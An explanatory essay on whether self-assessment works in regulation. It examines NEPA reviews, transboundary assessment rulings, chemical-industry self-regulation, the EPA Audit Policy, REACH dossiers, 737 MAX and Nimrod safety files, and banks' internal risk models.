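Two changes in spring 2025 weakened outside pressure on agencies. One was the Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which told judges to defer to agencies. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator had written an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found it inadequate, partly because the regulator had not fully studied the extra drilling the line would encourage or the refining of the oil hundreds of miles away.

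All eight justices who took part sided with the regulator. The majority held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it does not control, and that a flaw in a statement is not by itself a reason to cancel an approval unless the agency might have decided differently without it. In the terms of the earlier worked example, both points reduce the chance that a weak review will have consequences for the reviewer, and they remove one reason for writing a 3,600-page statement.

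The government withdrew the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which told every agency how to carry out NEPA, on 11 April 2025. Ruple, Pidot and Pleune (2025) write in *The Trump Administration's Self-Inflicted Problem* that this left the country without governmentwide NEPA rules for the first time in nearly 50 years. They predict that the withdrawal, which was meant to speed up permits, will cause more delay because agencies have lost their common standard. Many agencies issued their own procedures that summer.

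The early evidence concerns speed. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures for energy and mining projects, which allow about 14 days for a short assessment and 28 days for a full statement. In May it approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. The 13 oil and gas statements had taken almost four and a half years on average, although they covered much bigger developments. An 11-day review leaves almost no time for outsiders to find mistakes and the agency to correct them, and most of the improvement in the oil and gas cases came after the draft. Researchers could test whether projects have become more damaging by repeating the Wyoming comparison with wells approved before and after the change.

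### When the harm crosses a border

A government assessing a factory on its own side of a river may give little weight to the people on the other side. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, addressed this problem in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Uruguay had authorised two mills on a river it shares with Argentina, and one was already running. The Court held that general international law now requires an environmental assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border.

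The duty is limited. A state must carry out the assessment before work begins and monitor the effects afterwards, but the Court left each state to decide what the assessment should contain. It found that Uruguay had broken a treaty with Argentina by authorising the mills before giving the required notice and negotiating, but not that the working mill had polluted the river unlawfully. Argentina received a formal declaration of the procedural breach, and the mill kept operating.

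In 2015 the Court ruled against Costa Rica, which had begun building a road without first doing any assessment. The road was about 160 kilometres long, and much of it ran beside Nicaragua's San Juan River. Costa Rica argued that an emergency had excused it and pointed to studies it had made after work began. The Court rejected both arguments, because it saw no emergency that justified skipping the assessment, and a state has to assess the risk before it builds. But Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, since the road added at most about 2 per cent to the river's sediment load, and the remedy was again a declaration.

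Both governments lost on procedure but kept what they had built. The Court could easily tell that Costa Rica had done no assessment in advance, but it has set few standards for judging whether an assessment is good enough. Under the 2015 ruling, a state also makes its own preliminary judgement about whether a project is risky enough to need a full assessment. A neighbour that disagrees can go to the Court only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and the project may be finished by the time the judges rule.

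## Do firms that promise to police themselves pollute less?

Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. Their reports make up the Toxics Release Inventory, which researchers can use to follow thousands of plants from year to year and to compare firms that promised to police themselves with firms that did not. Because the factories supply the figures, the comparison depends partly on the honesty of the firms being compared.

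### Responsible Care without sanctions

After the Bhopal disaster, large American chemical companies found that the public blamed the whole industry. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the companies' trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

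The programme has ten guiding principles and six codes, which together list more than 100 management practices. Managers have to assess the risk of accidents, for example. According to Coglianese and Nash, managers also have to write an emergency plan, train staff and tell the surrounding community about the dangers. The codes listed what firms should organise without specifying the results they should achieve. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but in principle it could do so by using less office paper.

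Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside had to check the report. The association could expel a persistent offender but never did in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each year and each narrow line of business, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far it was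 above or below that level. They averaged each firm's plant scores and measured how much the firm improved each year.

Members were dirtier than non-members in the same lines of business when Responsible Care began, which fits the adverse selection that Lenox later described. They also improved more slowly, but this result is less secure because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for every fixed difference between firms. That stricter test relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it would probably have missed a modest effect in either direction. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

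The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps by drawing campaigners' attention to firms outside it. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the programme achieved.

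Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Toxic releases are an incomplete test of a programme that began after an accident. Better safety procedures might have prevented another Bhopal without changing a plant's ordinary emissions, but major accidents are too rare to compare in this way.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which other researchers consider highly successful. The institute twice chose to give the federal nuclear regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators therefore had reason to take the institute's reviews seriously. But there were also fewer of them than chemical firms, and they competed less with one another, so the regulator's power may not fully explain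 the institute's success.

### Correcting for who joined

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 2,735 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. They tried to correct for differences between firms that volunteer and firms that do not by using instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a firm joins but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant in question.

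Suppose local regulators put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, and Dow joins Responsible Care as a result. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, and it should become cleaner if the programme works. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this logic to several features of a firm's other plants: their neighbourhoods, how polluting their lines of business were, and how much of their pollution fell under strict federal standards.

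This method works only for firms with more than one plant. For the full sample, the researchers used three other facts: whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, whether it had been in the programme the year before, and what share of other plants in the same line of business took part.

Before the correction, members' plants emitted roughly 20 per cent more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants. After it, the gap was about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 per cent less pollution to 12 per cent more. Most of the original gap therefore came from the kind of firm that joined, but the programme was very unlikely to have cut pollution by much. In some versions of the analysis, members polluted 7 to 9 per cent more than comparable non-members.

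Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants, and their estimate published in 2013 was much worse for the programme. Plants whose owners took part emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the sample, so membership offset about four years of reductions. The estimate changed so much between the two versions that the exact figure is not very reliable, but neither version showed a benefit.

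The method can mislead if pressure on a firm in one state changes how it operates in another. Dow might respond to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest production to Louisiana, which would make membership look harmful even if it had no effect. Or it might develop a cleaner process in New Jersey and use it everywhere, which would make membership look helpful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that neither happens on a significant scale. Their statistical checks found no sign of a problem, but such checks cannot prove the assumption right.

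Simple averages make members look better than the corrected estimates do. From 1990 to 2000, members' average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. A few extremely dirty plants can dominate an average like this, and members started from a much higher level, so the corrected estimates are better evidence. But an association could still accurately quote the simple averages to advertise its success.

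Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention two reasons why joining a clean-up programme might increase pollution: regulators may watch members less closely, and firms may treat membership as a substitute for cutting emissions. They could not tell from their data whether either explanation was right.

### After outside certification

From 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, required members to obtain certification from an outside body. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the industry resisted his findings at first but then changed the programme's leadership, introduced outside verification and designed a system to discipline firms that did not comply. His later research "seems to suggest" that these steps helped. Participants had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing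 the toxic chemicals they generated.

King's change of assessment matters because he was a leading critic of the programme, but he also credits his own research with helping to bring about the reform, so he has some stake in its success. The 2005 article he cites for the improvement is about certification under ISO 14001, a general environmental management standard, and it can cover at most the first few years of the new regime. Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison of members and non-members using data from well after 2002. Anyone who did so would also have to check whether certifiers are strict with the firms that pay them.

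### A discount for confessing

In the early 1990s the brewer Coors audited its operations in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. Coors told the state authorities, who would probably never have found out otherwise. The authorities then sought more than $1 million in fines. Companies concluded that looking for their own violations could be expensive.

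In 1995 the EPA responded to such complaints with its Audit Policy. An EPA fine recovers the money a firm saved by breaking the law and adds a punishment, called the "gravity" component. Under the policy, the EPA waives the whole gravity component if a firm finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 and takes steps to prevent a recurrence. It waives 75 per cent of it if the firm found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions. Repeated violations and violations that caused serious harm do not qualify. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used the policy between 1997 and 2003.

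That number is less impressive than it looks, because most of the violations that facilities disclosed were failures to report or keep records. Of 600 violations that the EPA publicised in one batch in 1998, 511 came from a single telephone company, GTE, which had not told state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues (2002), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared all the Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with cases the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the violations that firms disclosed, but only 17 per cent of those that the EPA found.

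Paperwork can matter, since a fire crew needs to know whether a burning building contains acid. Pfaff and colleagues therefore also compared the fines the EPA proposed before any discount. The average was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, $17,800 for one the EPA handled through its own administrative courts, and $527,236 for one it took to federal court. Disclosed violations usually drew lower fines even when firms had broken the same section of the same law.

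The design of the discount may explain much of this pattern. Let F be the total fine, x the punitive share of it, and p the chance that the EPA discovers the violation by itself. The EPA waives the punitive share for a firm that reports the violation, so that firm pays F(1 − x). A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF. Whatever the size of the fine, reporting therefore saves money only if x is greater than 1 − p, the chance of escaping detection.

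Suppose the EPA has a 10 per cent chance of discovering any given violation, and waives the punitive part of the fine if a firm confesses. A firm that forgot to file a form saved almost nothing, so 95 per cent of its $10,000 fine might be punitive. It would pay $500 if it confessed and an expected $1,000 if it kept quiet. Another firm saved a lot of money by not installing a filter, so only 40 per cent of its $1 million fine is punitive. It would pay $600,000 if it confessed and an expected $100,000 if it kept quiet.

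Pfaff and colleagues could not test this explanation fully, because the EPA's records did not separate the two parts of the fine. Other explanations are possible, since the policy excludes the most harmful violations and auditors may find missing forms more easily than leaks. But the calculation does show why a larger discount would not solve the problem. If the EPA let firms keep the money they saved by not installing a filter, they could profit by delaying the installation and confessing just before an inspection.

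### Which firms keep the promise?

A firm that uses the Audit Policy also promises to keep policing itself. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which firms kept such promises, using a sample of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

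Surveillance helps and threats do not, perhaps because a manager who signs up under threat mainly wants to make the immediate problem go away. The EPA has sometimes combined its offer of leniency with a warning. For example, it told small steel mills that they had a "unique opportunity" to disclose violations before it stepped up inspections. Short and Toffel argue that some firms are willing to regulate themselves on principle, and that the wrong kind of enforcement can weaken this willingness. The EPA may also have threatened firms that it already distrusted and that would have broken their promises anyway.

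*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that, on average, facilities that committed to self-policing later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic chemicals. This is better evidence than the improvement in compliance records that the two researchers had reported a year earlier, because regulators inspected facilities less often after the facilities disclosed a violation. Inspectors who visit less often will probably find fewer violations, even if compliance hasn't improved.

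Toffel and Short found the benefit mainly among facilities with clean records, and found no evidence of it among facilities with a history of violations. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, because they significantly reduced inspections only at the facilities with clean records. That saved them work and let them concentrate on worse offenders. But this means the Audit Policy mostly helped firms that were already fairly careful, and gave regulators no substitute for inspecting the rest.

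### Do inspections make firms confess?

Studies of the Audit Policy disagree on whether fear of exposure makes firms more willing to disclose violations. In earlier work, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for special attention. Stretesky (2006), in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used the policy. He found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions made disclosure more likely. Disclosure was more common among large companies, and more common for reporting failures than for illegal emissions.

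Stretesky's result conflicts with Short and Toffel's earlier finding, but not with their 2010 finding, which was about which firms keep a promise rather than which firms confess. The likely reason for the conflict is his comparison group, the 551 companies that had not used the policy. All of them had been caught breaking an environmental law, and inspections are one of the main ways to catch a company, so the group probably contained an unusually large share of heavily inspected companies.

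A hypothetical example shows how this could hide a real effect. Suppose 1,000 companies are breaking the law, and inspectors visit half of them often and half rarely. Frequent inspection doubles the chance of disclosure, from 10 to 20 per cent. Among the companies that keep quiet, inspectors catch 18 per cent of those they visit often and 8 per cent of those they visit rarely.

| | Often inspected | Rarely inspected | Share often inspected |
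|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose a violation | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Keep quiet and get caught | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| Keep quiet and escape | 328 | 414 | 44% |

Comparing only the companies that disclosed violations with those that were caught hides the effect of inspections on disclosure, because both groups were inspected equally often. Including the companies that escaped detection would reveal the effect, because only 47 per cent of all companies that did not disclose were inspected often.

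The studies' different scopes, as well as the comparison group, may explain the disagreement. Stretesky looked at whole companies and at every kind of environmental law over two years, while Short and Toffel looked at individual facilities. In 2005 he and a colleague had compared disclosing companies with companies that regulators had caught violating the Clean Air Act. Toffel and Short report that the disclosing companies in that study were more often in industries and regions with many inspections. Together, these results favour the view that inspections encourage disclosure, although much of what firms disclose is minor.

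### Plans that the law requires

Responsible Care and the Audit Policy are both voluntary. In the 1990s, 14 American states instead passed laws that required plants to review their use of toxic chemicals and write their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not specify how much a plant had to cut. The best-known example is Massachusetts' Toxics Use Reduction Act, under which most facilities said they had carried out some of their own ideas.

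In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used the differences between states as a natural experiment, following just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants subject to a planning law reduced their total releases of toxic chemicals more than other plants did, and they were more likely to take steps to produce less pollution in the first place.

Bennear's finding is the strongest evidence that a compulsory self-review can reduce harm even when the law sets no target. The state chose which plants had to plan, so the result can't come from more careful firms signing up. Bennear also found that plants changed their practices, which makes it more plausible that planning caused the fall in releases. The result fits Coglianese and Lazer's argument that requiring a firm to look for improvements can uncover some it is willing to make anyway. If that is the main mechanism, the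 effect should fade once firms have made the cheapest improvements.

The data have a serious problem. A plant has to report a chemical to the federal inventory only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Suppose a plant processes 26,000 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds. The next year it processes 24,000 pounds and releases about 1,850. Its releases have fallen by about 8 per cent, but the plant no longer has to report them, so a researcher may record a fall of 100 per cent.

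EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that produced Bennear's study, estimates that such thresholds may account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. They could also put 45 per cent of facilities in the wrong quarter of a ranking by releases.

The effect on Bennear's result depends on how much of the decline was also illusory in states without planning laws. Suppose reported releases fell by 30 per cent in states with planning laws and by 20 per cent elsewhere. If 40 per cent of the decline was illusory in both groups, the true falls were 18 and 12 per cent, and planning still helped. If the illusion affected only the states with planning laws, the true falls were 18 and 20 per cent, and the apparent benefit disappears. Some imbalance is possible, because a plant that drops below a state's threshold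 can escape state paperwork as well as federal reporting, but one this extreme is unlikely, since the federal thresholds apply in every state.

Another difficulty is that states chose whether to pass the planning laws, even though plants did not choose whether to be covered by them. A legislature that passes such a law probably cares more about pollution than one that does not, and may have adopted other measures at about the same time. Some of the laws also required plants to publish more information about the chemicals they used, so public pressure could have caused part of the improvement. The sample of 31,000 plants makes the study look more precise than it is, because only 14 states passed the laws whose effect Bennear wanted to measure.

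The plants' reports may be inaccurate too. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of state pollution-prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the figures. Under a planning law, a plant might learn to measure its emissions properly, so that they appear to rise, or it might have a reason to report less than it emits. Researchers could settle part of the question by comparing the reports with independent air measurements near the plants.

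## How reliable are safety files that firms write about their own products?

Safety files are harder to check than a factory's emissions report, which outsiders can test with an air monitor nearby. The files mostly contain predictions, and outsiders seldom see the evidence behind them. In four regimes, however, somebody later examined the files: European chemical registrations, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, the safety case for a British military aircraft, and banks' estimates of their own loan risks. Investigators examined the two aircraft files because people had died, so those cases show how a file can fail but not how often. Failure rates can be calculated for the chemical and bank files.

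### Missing tests in chemical registrations

Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, a company that makes or imports more than one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Müller and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard information the company must supply and the rules for omitting some of it. For example, a company may argue that results for a similar chemical make a new test unnecessary. The company writes that argument itself, and ECHA checks only some of the files.

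| Checks | Number | Share needing more data |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA, up to the end of 2013 | Over 1,000 | 69% |
| ECHA, 2016 | 183 | 92% |
| ECHA, 2017 | 222 | 68% |
| ECHA, 2018 | 286 | 74% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 13 | 46% |

ECHA's head of evaluation gave the first figure at a workshop held by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), and said that ECHA had mostly not chosen the files at random (BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*). The counts for the next three years come from Citeline's *ECHA Report*, the Food Packaging Forum, and Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. ECHA focuses its checks on substances it is concerned about, so these rates probably overstate the problem across all files. Britain has run its own version of REACH since leaving the EU. The British figure comes from HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in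 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* and covers too few files to show a trend.

The missing information was often important. According to Food Packaging Forum, the most common gaps concerned harm to unborn children, genetic damage, effects on fertility and long-term poisoning of aquatic life.

BfR and the German Environment Agency jointly assessed more than 3,800 files, which they selected by tonnage rather than on suspicion. The files covered substances that companies made or imported in quantities of at least 100 tonnes a year. For substances in the 100 to 1,000 tonne range, the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) reports that on average 31 per cent of the entries for a given type of hazard met the rules, 24 per cent broke them, and reviewers could not reach a verdict on another 31 per cent.

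The 24 per cent is a share of entries, though some summaries present it as a share of files, which makes industry look much better than ECHA's figures do. CIRS's *Nearly half of REACH dossiers possibly non compliant* reports that 46 per cent of entries on harm to wildlife failed, so if every file contained such an entry, at least 46 per cent of files had a fault. The reviewers considered eight types of hazard. If each of the eight entries failed independently at the average rate, about 89 per cent of files (1 − 0.76⁸) would have a fault. Failures probably cluster in the files of careless companies, so the true share may well lie between those two numbers.

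ECHA planned to check about 30 per cent of registered substances by 2027 in response to the poor results. In 2025 it made 214 checks, which covered nearly 1,200 files, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations*. Thirteen of those files came from companies that had left a joint registration to submit their own, and almost all 13 broke the rules. By then, ECHA had reviewed 23.5 per cent of all files. Its report on five years of REACH, published in 2026, found that files had improved, but poor data and late updates were still a problem, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

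ECHA says that most companies supplied adequate data once it asked, which suggests that many could have done so at the start. Companies can save money by waiting. If a test costs €200,000, the chance of a check is 23.5 per cent, and the only consequence of being caught is having to do the test, leaving it out reduces the expected cost to €47,000. Companies also have a better reason to hesitate, since many of the tests use animals and the law encourages alternatives.

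Self-assessment under REACH works only if somebody makes the company find out whether its substance is harmful. A chemical company knows how it makes a substance and who buys it, but it may have no idea whether the substance harms a foetus, because nobody has done the test. This limits the usual defence of self-assessment, which is that the maker knows most about its product.

### How the 737 MAX software escaped full review

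Boeing knew more about the 737 MAX than its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did, and some of what it knew should have stopped the design. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The agency approved the aircraft in March 2017 as the twelfth variant of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

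The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), meant to make it handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a signal from a single sensor (Fortune, 2020). The sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

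In certification, engineers list the ways a system can fail and rate the effect of each failure. FAA guidance allows a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "catastrophic" one only about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Under a "catastrophic" rating, Boeing could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

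The lower rating relied on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed they would respond in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. But in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

Boeing's MCAS software originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents to the FAA detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed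 said they did not.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to downplay its MCAS software. Airlines would save money if their 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without simulator training, and a "new" system might have required that training. House investigators concluded that Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and avoided presenting it as new, partly to escape closer FAA scrutiny (Good Morning America). They also found conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who were meant to represent the FAA.

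The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the safety board and the inspector general support its account of the hazard rating and the software change. Stephen Dickson, who then ran the FAA, conceded in 2019 that certification could improve but denied that the system was broken. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said "the problem was it was compliant and people died" in response to Boeing's and the FAA's conclusion that the certification followed the rules.

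Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, such as changes to flight-control software. The law also lets the FAA approve or reject the company employees who act on the agency's behalf, and bans managers from interfering with them.

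The law did not remove the pressure on those employees. In February 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's structure still made it possible to retaliate against them, for example over pay. In September 2025 the FAA proposed about $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for several violations, including an incident in which a Boeing employee pressed one of the company's FAA representatives to approve a 737 MAX that the representative believed did not meet the standards. The representative's objection suggests that professional norms can hold under pressure, but that pressure came years after the reform.

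The FAA nevertheless began to return some authority. It renewed Boeing's right to act on its behalf for three years from June 2025. That September it allowed the company to issue final airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. This gives the FAA comparable aircraft checked by its own inspectors, which it lacked in 2017. If FAA inspectors find more faults in their weeks than Boeing does in its own, the company is probably being too lenient. However, these certificates concern the condition of each finished aircraft, so they would not reveal a wrong hazard rating in the design.

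The ten-second test is the best evidence for the view that makers know the most about their products, and also against trusting their summaries. No official could have produced it by reading Boeing's documents. Even if the government had taken back all certification, FAA engineers would still have needed Boeing to tell them about the test and the larger tail movement.

### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

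On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, probably because fuel touched a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed, and that earlier incidents should have alerted the people responsible.

The Nimrod aircraft had a safety case, a document that is supposed to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that they are under control. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, wrote it with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, ending in March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

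After the accident the government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His review, published in 2009, found that the people writing the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they looked for documents that would confirm this. Haddon-Cave compared their approach to archaeology, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

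Thirty years without such a rare disaster was weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe. The aircraft had also changed during that time. Engineers had introduced two of the three flaws after it entered service, and its parts had aged.

The file was also unfinished. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the review's summary, says that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Anyone who counted the entries could have seen this. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not told the ministry the scale of the gap when it handed the work over, that ministry staff had not read the reports carefully, and that QinetiQ, the outside adviser, had approved the work without reading the reports properly.

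Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. That conclusion is easier to reach once investigators know where the fire started, and an honest team might have ranked other hazards higher. But anyone could have inspected the fuel pipes and the hot pipe, and an honest team would at least have had to investigate the open hazards.

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the teams that buy and manage aircraft. Defence Equipment & Support, its procurement organisation, credits the review with far-reaching improvements, though it is assessing its own ministry. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave recalled that the review had also recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. Haddon-Cave also listed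 the faults of the old regime, including excessive length, obscure language, audits that examined only the process, and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft.

That last fault weakens the claim that a product's maker knows the most about it. BAE had the drawings, but the crews and mechanics knew how a 30-year-old aircraft leaked and wore out. A sound safety case needed both kinds of knowledge, but the one the ministry paid for drew mainly on the drawings.

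### What banks told supervisors and what they charged borrowers

Loans allow a much more exact test than aircraft, because thousands of borrowers default and each bank has recorded in advance how likely it thought default was. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The basic international rule requires capital equal to 8 per cent of each loan multiplied by a "risk weight". A €100 loan needs €8 of capital at a risk weight of 100 per cent and €4 at 50 per cent.

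The Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks set these weights with their own models. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default in the next year, and a lower estimate reduces its capital requirement. Supervisors have to approve each model first. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the 45 German banks that adopted the system, using data on loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012.

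These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, so a company might borrow from one bank whose estimate already affected the bank's capital requirement and from another whose estimate did not yet. Both banks were predicting the same event, but for the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not.

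The estimates that mattered were also below actual default rates in every year of the study. The banks' other estimates roughly matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. Behn and colleagues divided the loans under the new system into four equal groups by reported risk.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults, as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, on the bank's estimate | The same, using actual defaults |
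|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The error was largest for loans with the lowest risk estimates, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital the most. Sorting loans by their estimates would put some that were low by chance in the lowest group, but that cannot explain why the estimates were too low on average. Banks with thinner capital also reported lower risk for the same borrowers. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital in total, or 76 per cent more for the unsecured part of these loans, if the rules had used actual defaults instead of the banks' estimates.

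Honest mistakes could produce some of this pattern. The bank most optimistic about a company is the most likely to win its business, so banks will tend to make the loans whose risk they have underestimated. But an optimistic bank should charge less interest, and these banks charged more interest on the loans whose risk they understated, even to the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that the banks knew the real risk. The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on defaults, because they had to infer interest rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

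Banks understated risk mainly on loans they made after the reform, where it was harder to notice, more than by lowering their estimates for old loans when a portfolio moved to the new system. Supervisors examined one model at a time and did not see the loans' interest rates, so even an official with the power to reject a model could easily miss the bias.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar motive in the United States. They examined large loans that several banks shared, and measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median estimate for the same loan. They did not compare the estimates with defaults. Their sample had 15 banks and 14,870 loans, from 2010 to 2013. On average, one bank was 25 per cent below the median and another was 69 per cent above it. Banks with a main capital ratio one percentage point lower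 reported default risks about 0.07 percentage points lower.

A more relaxed attitude to risk at weaker banks probably doesn't fully explain the pattern. It also appeared when Plosser and Santos followed the same bank over time, and it was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders have less information. The weaker banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged.

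Not every bank biases its figures. Firestone and Rezende (2013) studied nine large American banks in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* and found that the banks often disagreed widely about the same loan, but only a few gave consistently higher or lower estimates than the others. This fits the other two studies if the bias is mostly in banks that are short of capital.

Regulators have since limited how far banks can lower their capital requirements by using their own models. In 2017 the international Basel Committee agreed on a floor, which Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* puts at 72.5 per cent of the standard formula's requirement. If the formula requires €100 million of capital and a bank's models produce €50 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. The floor reduces the reward for understating risk but doesn't remove it. A bank whose accurate figure is €90 million could still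 hold €17.5 million less by understating its risk.

American regulators proposed a more drastic change in March 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would abolish the "advanced approaches", which let the largest banks use their own models for credit risk, and require those banks to use a common formula instead. Banks could still model their trading risks. *US blows the floors off Basel III* reports that the regulators also dropped the floor they had once pushed for. On 1 December 2026, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

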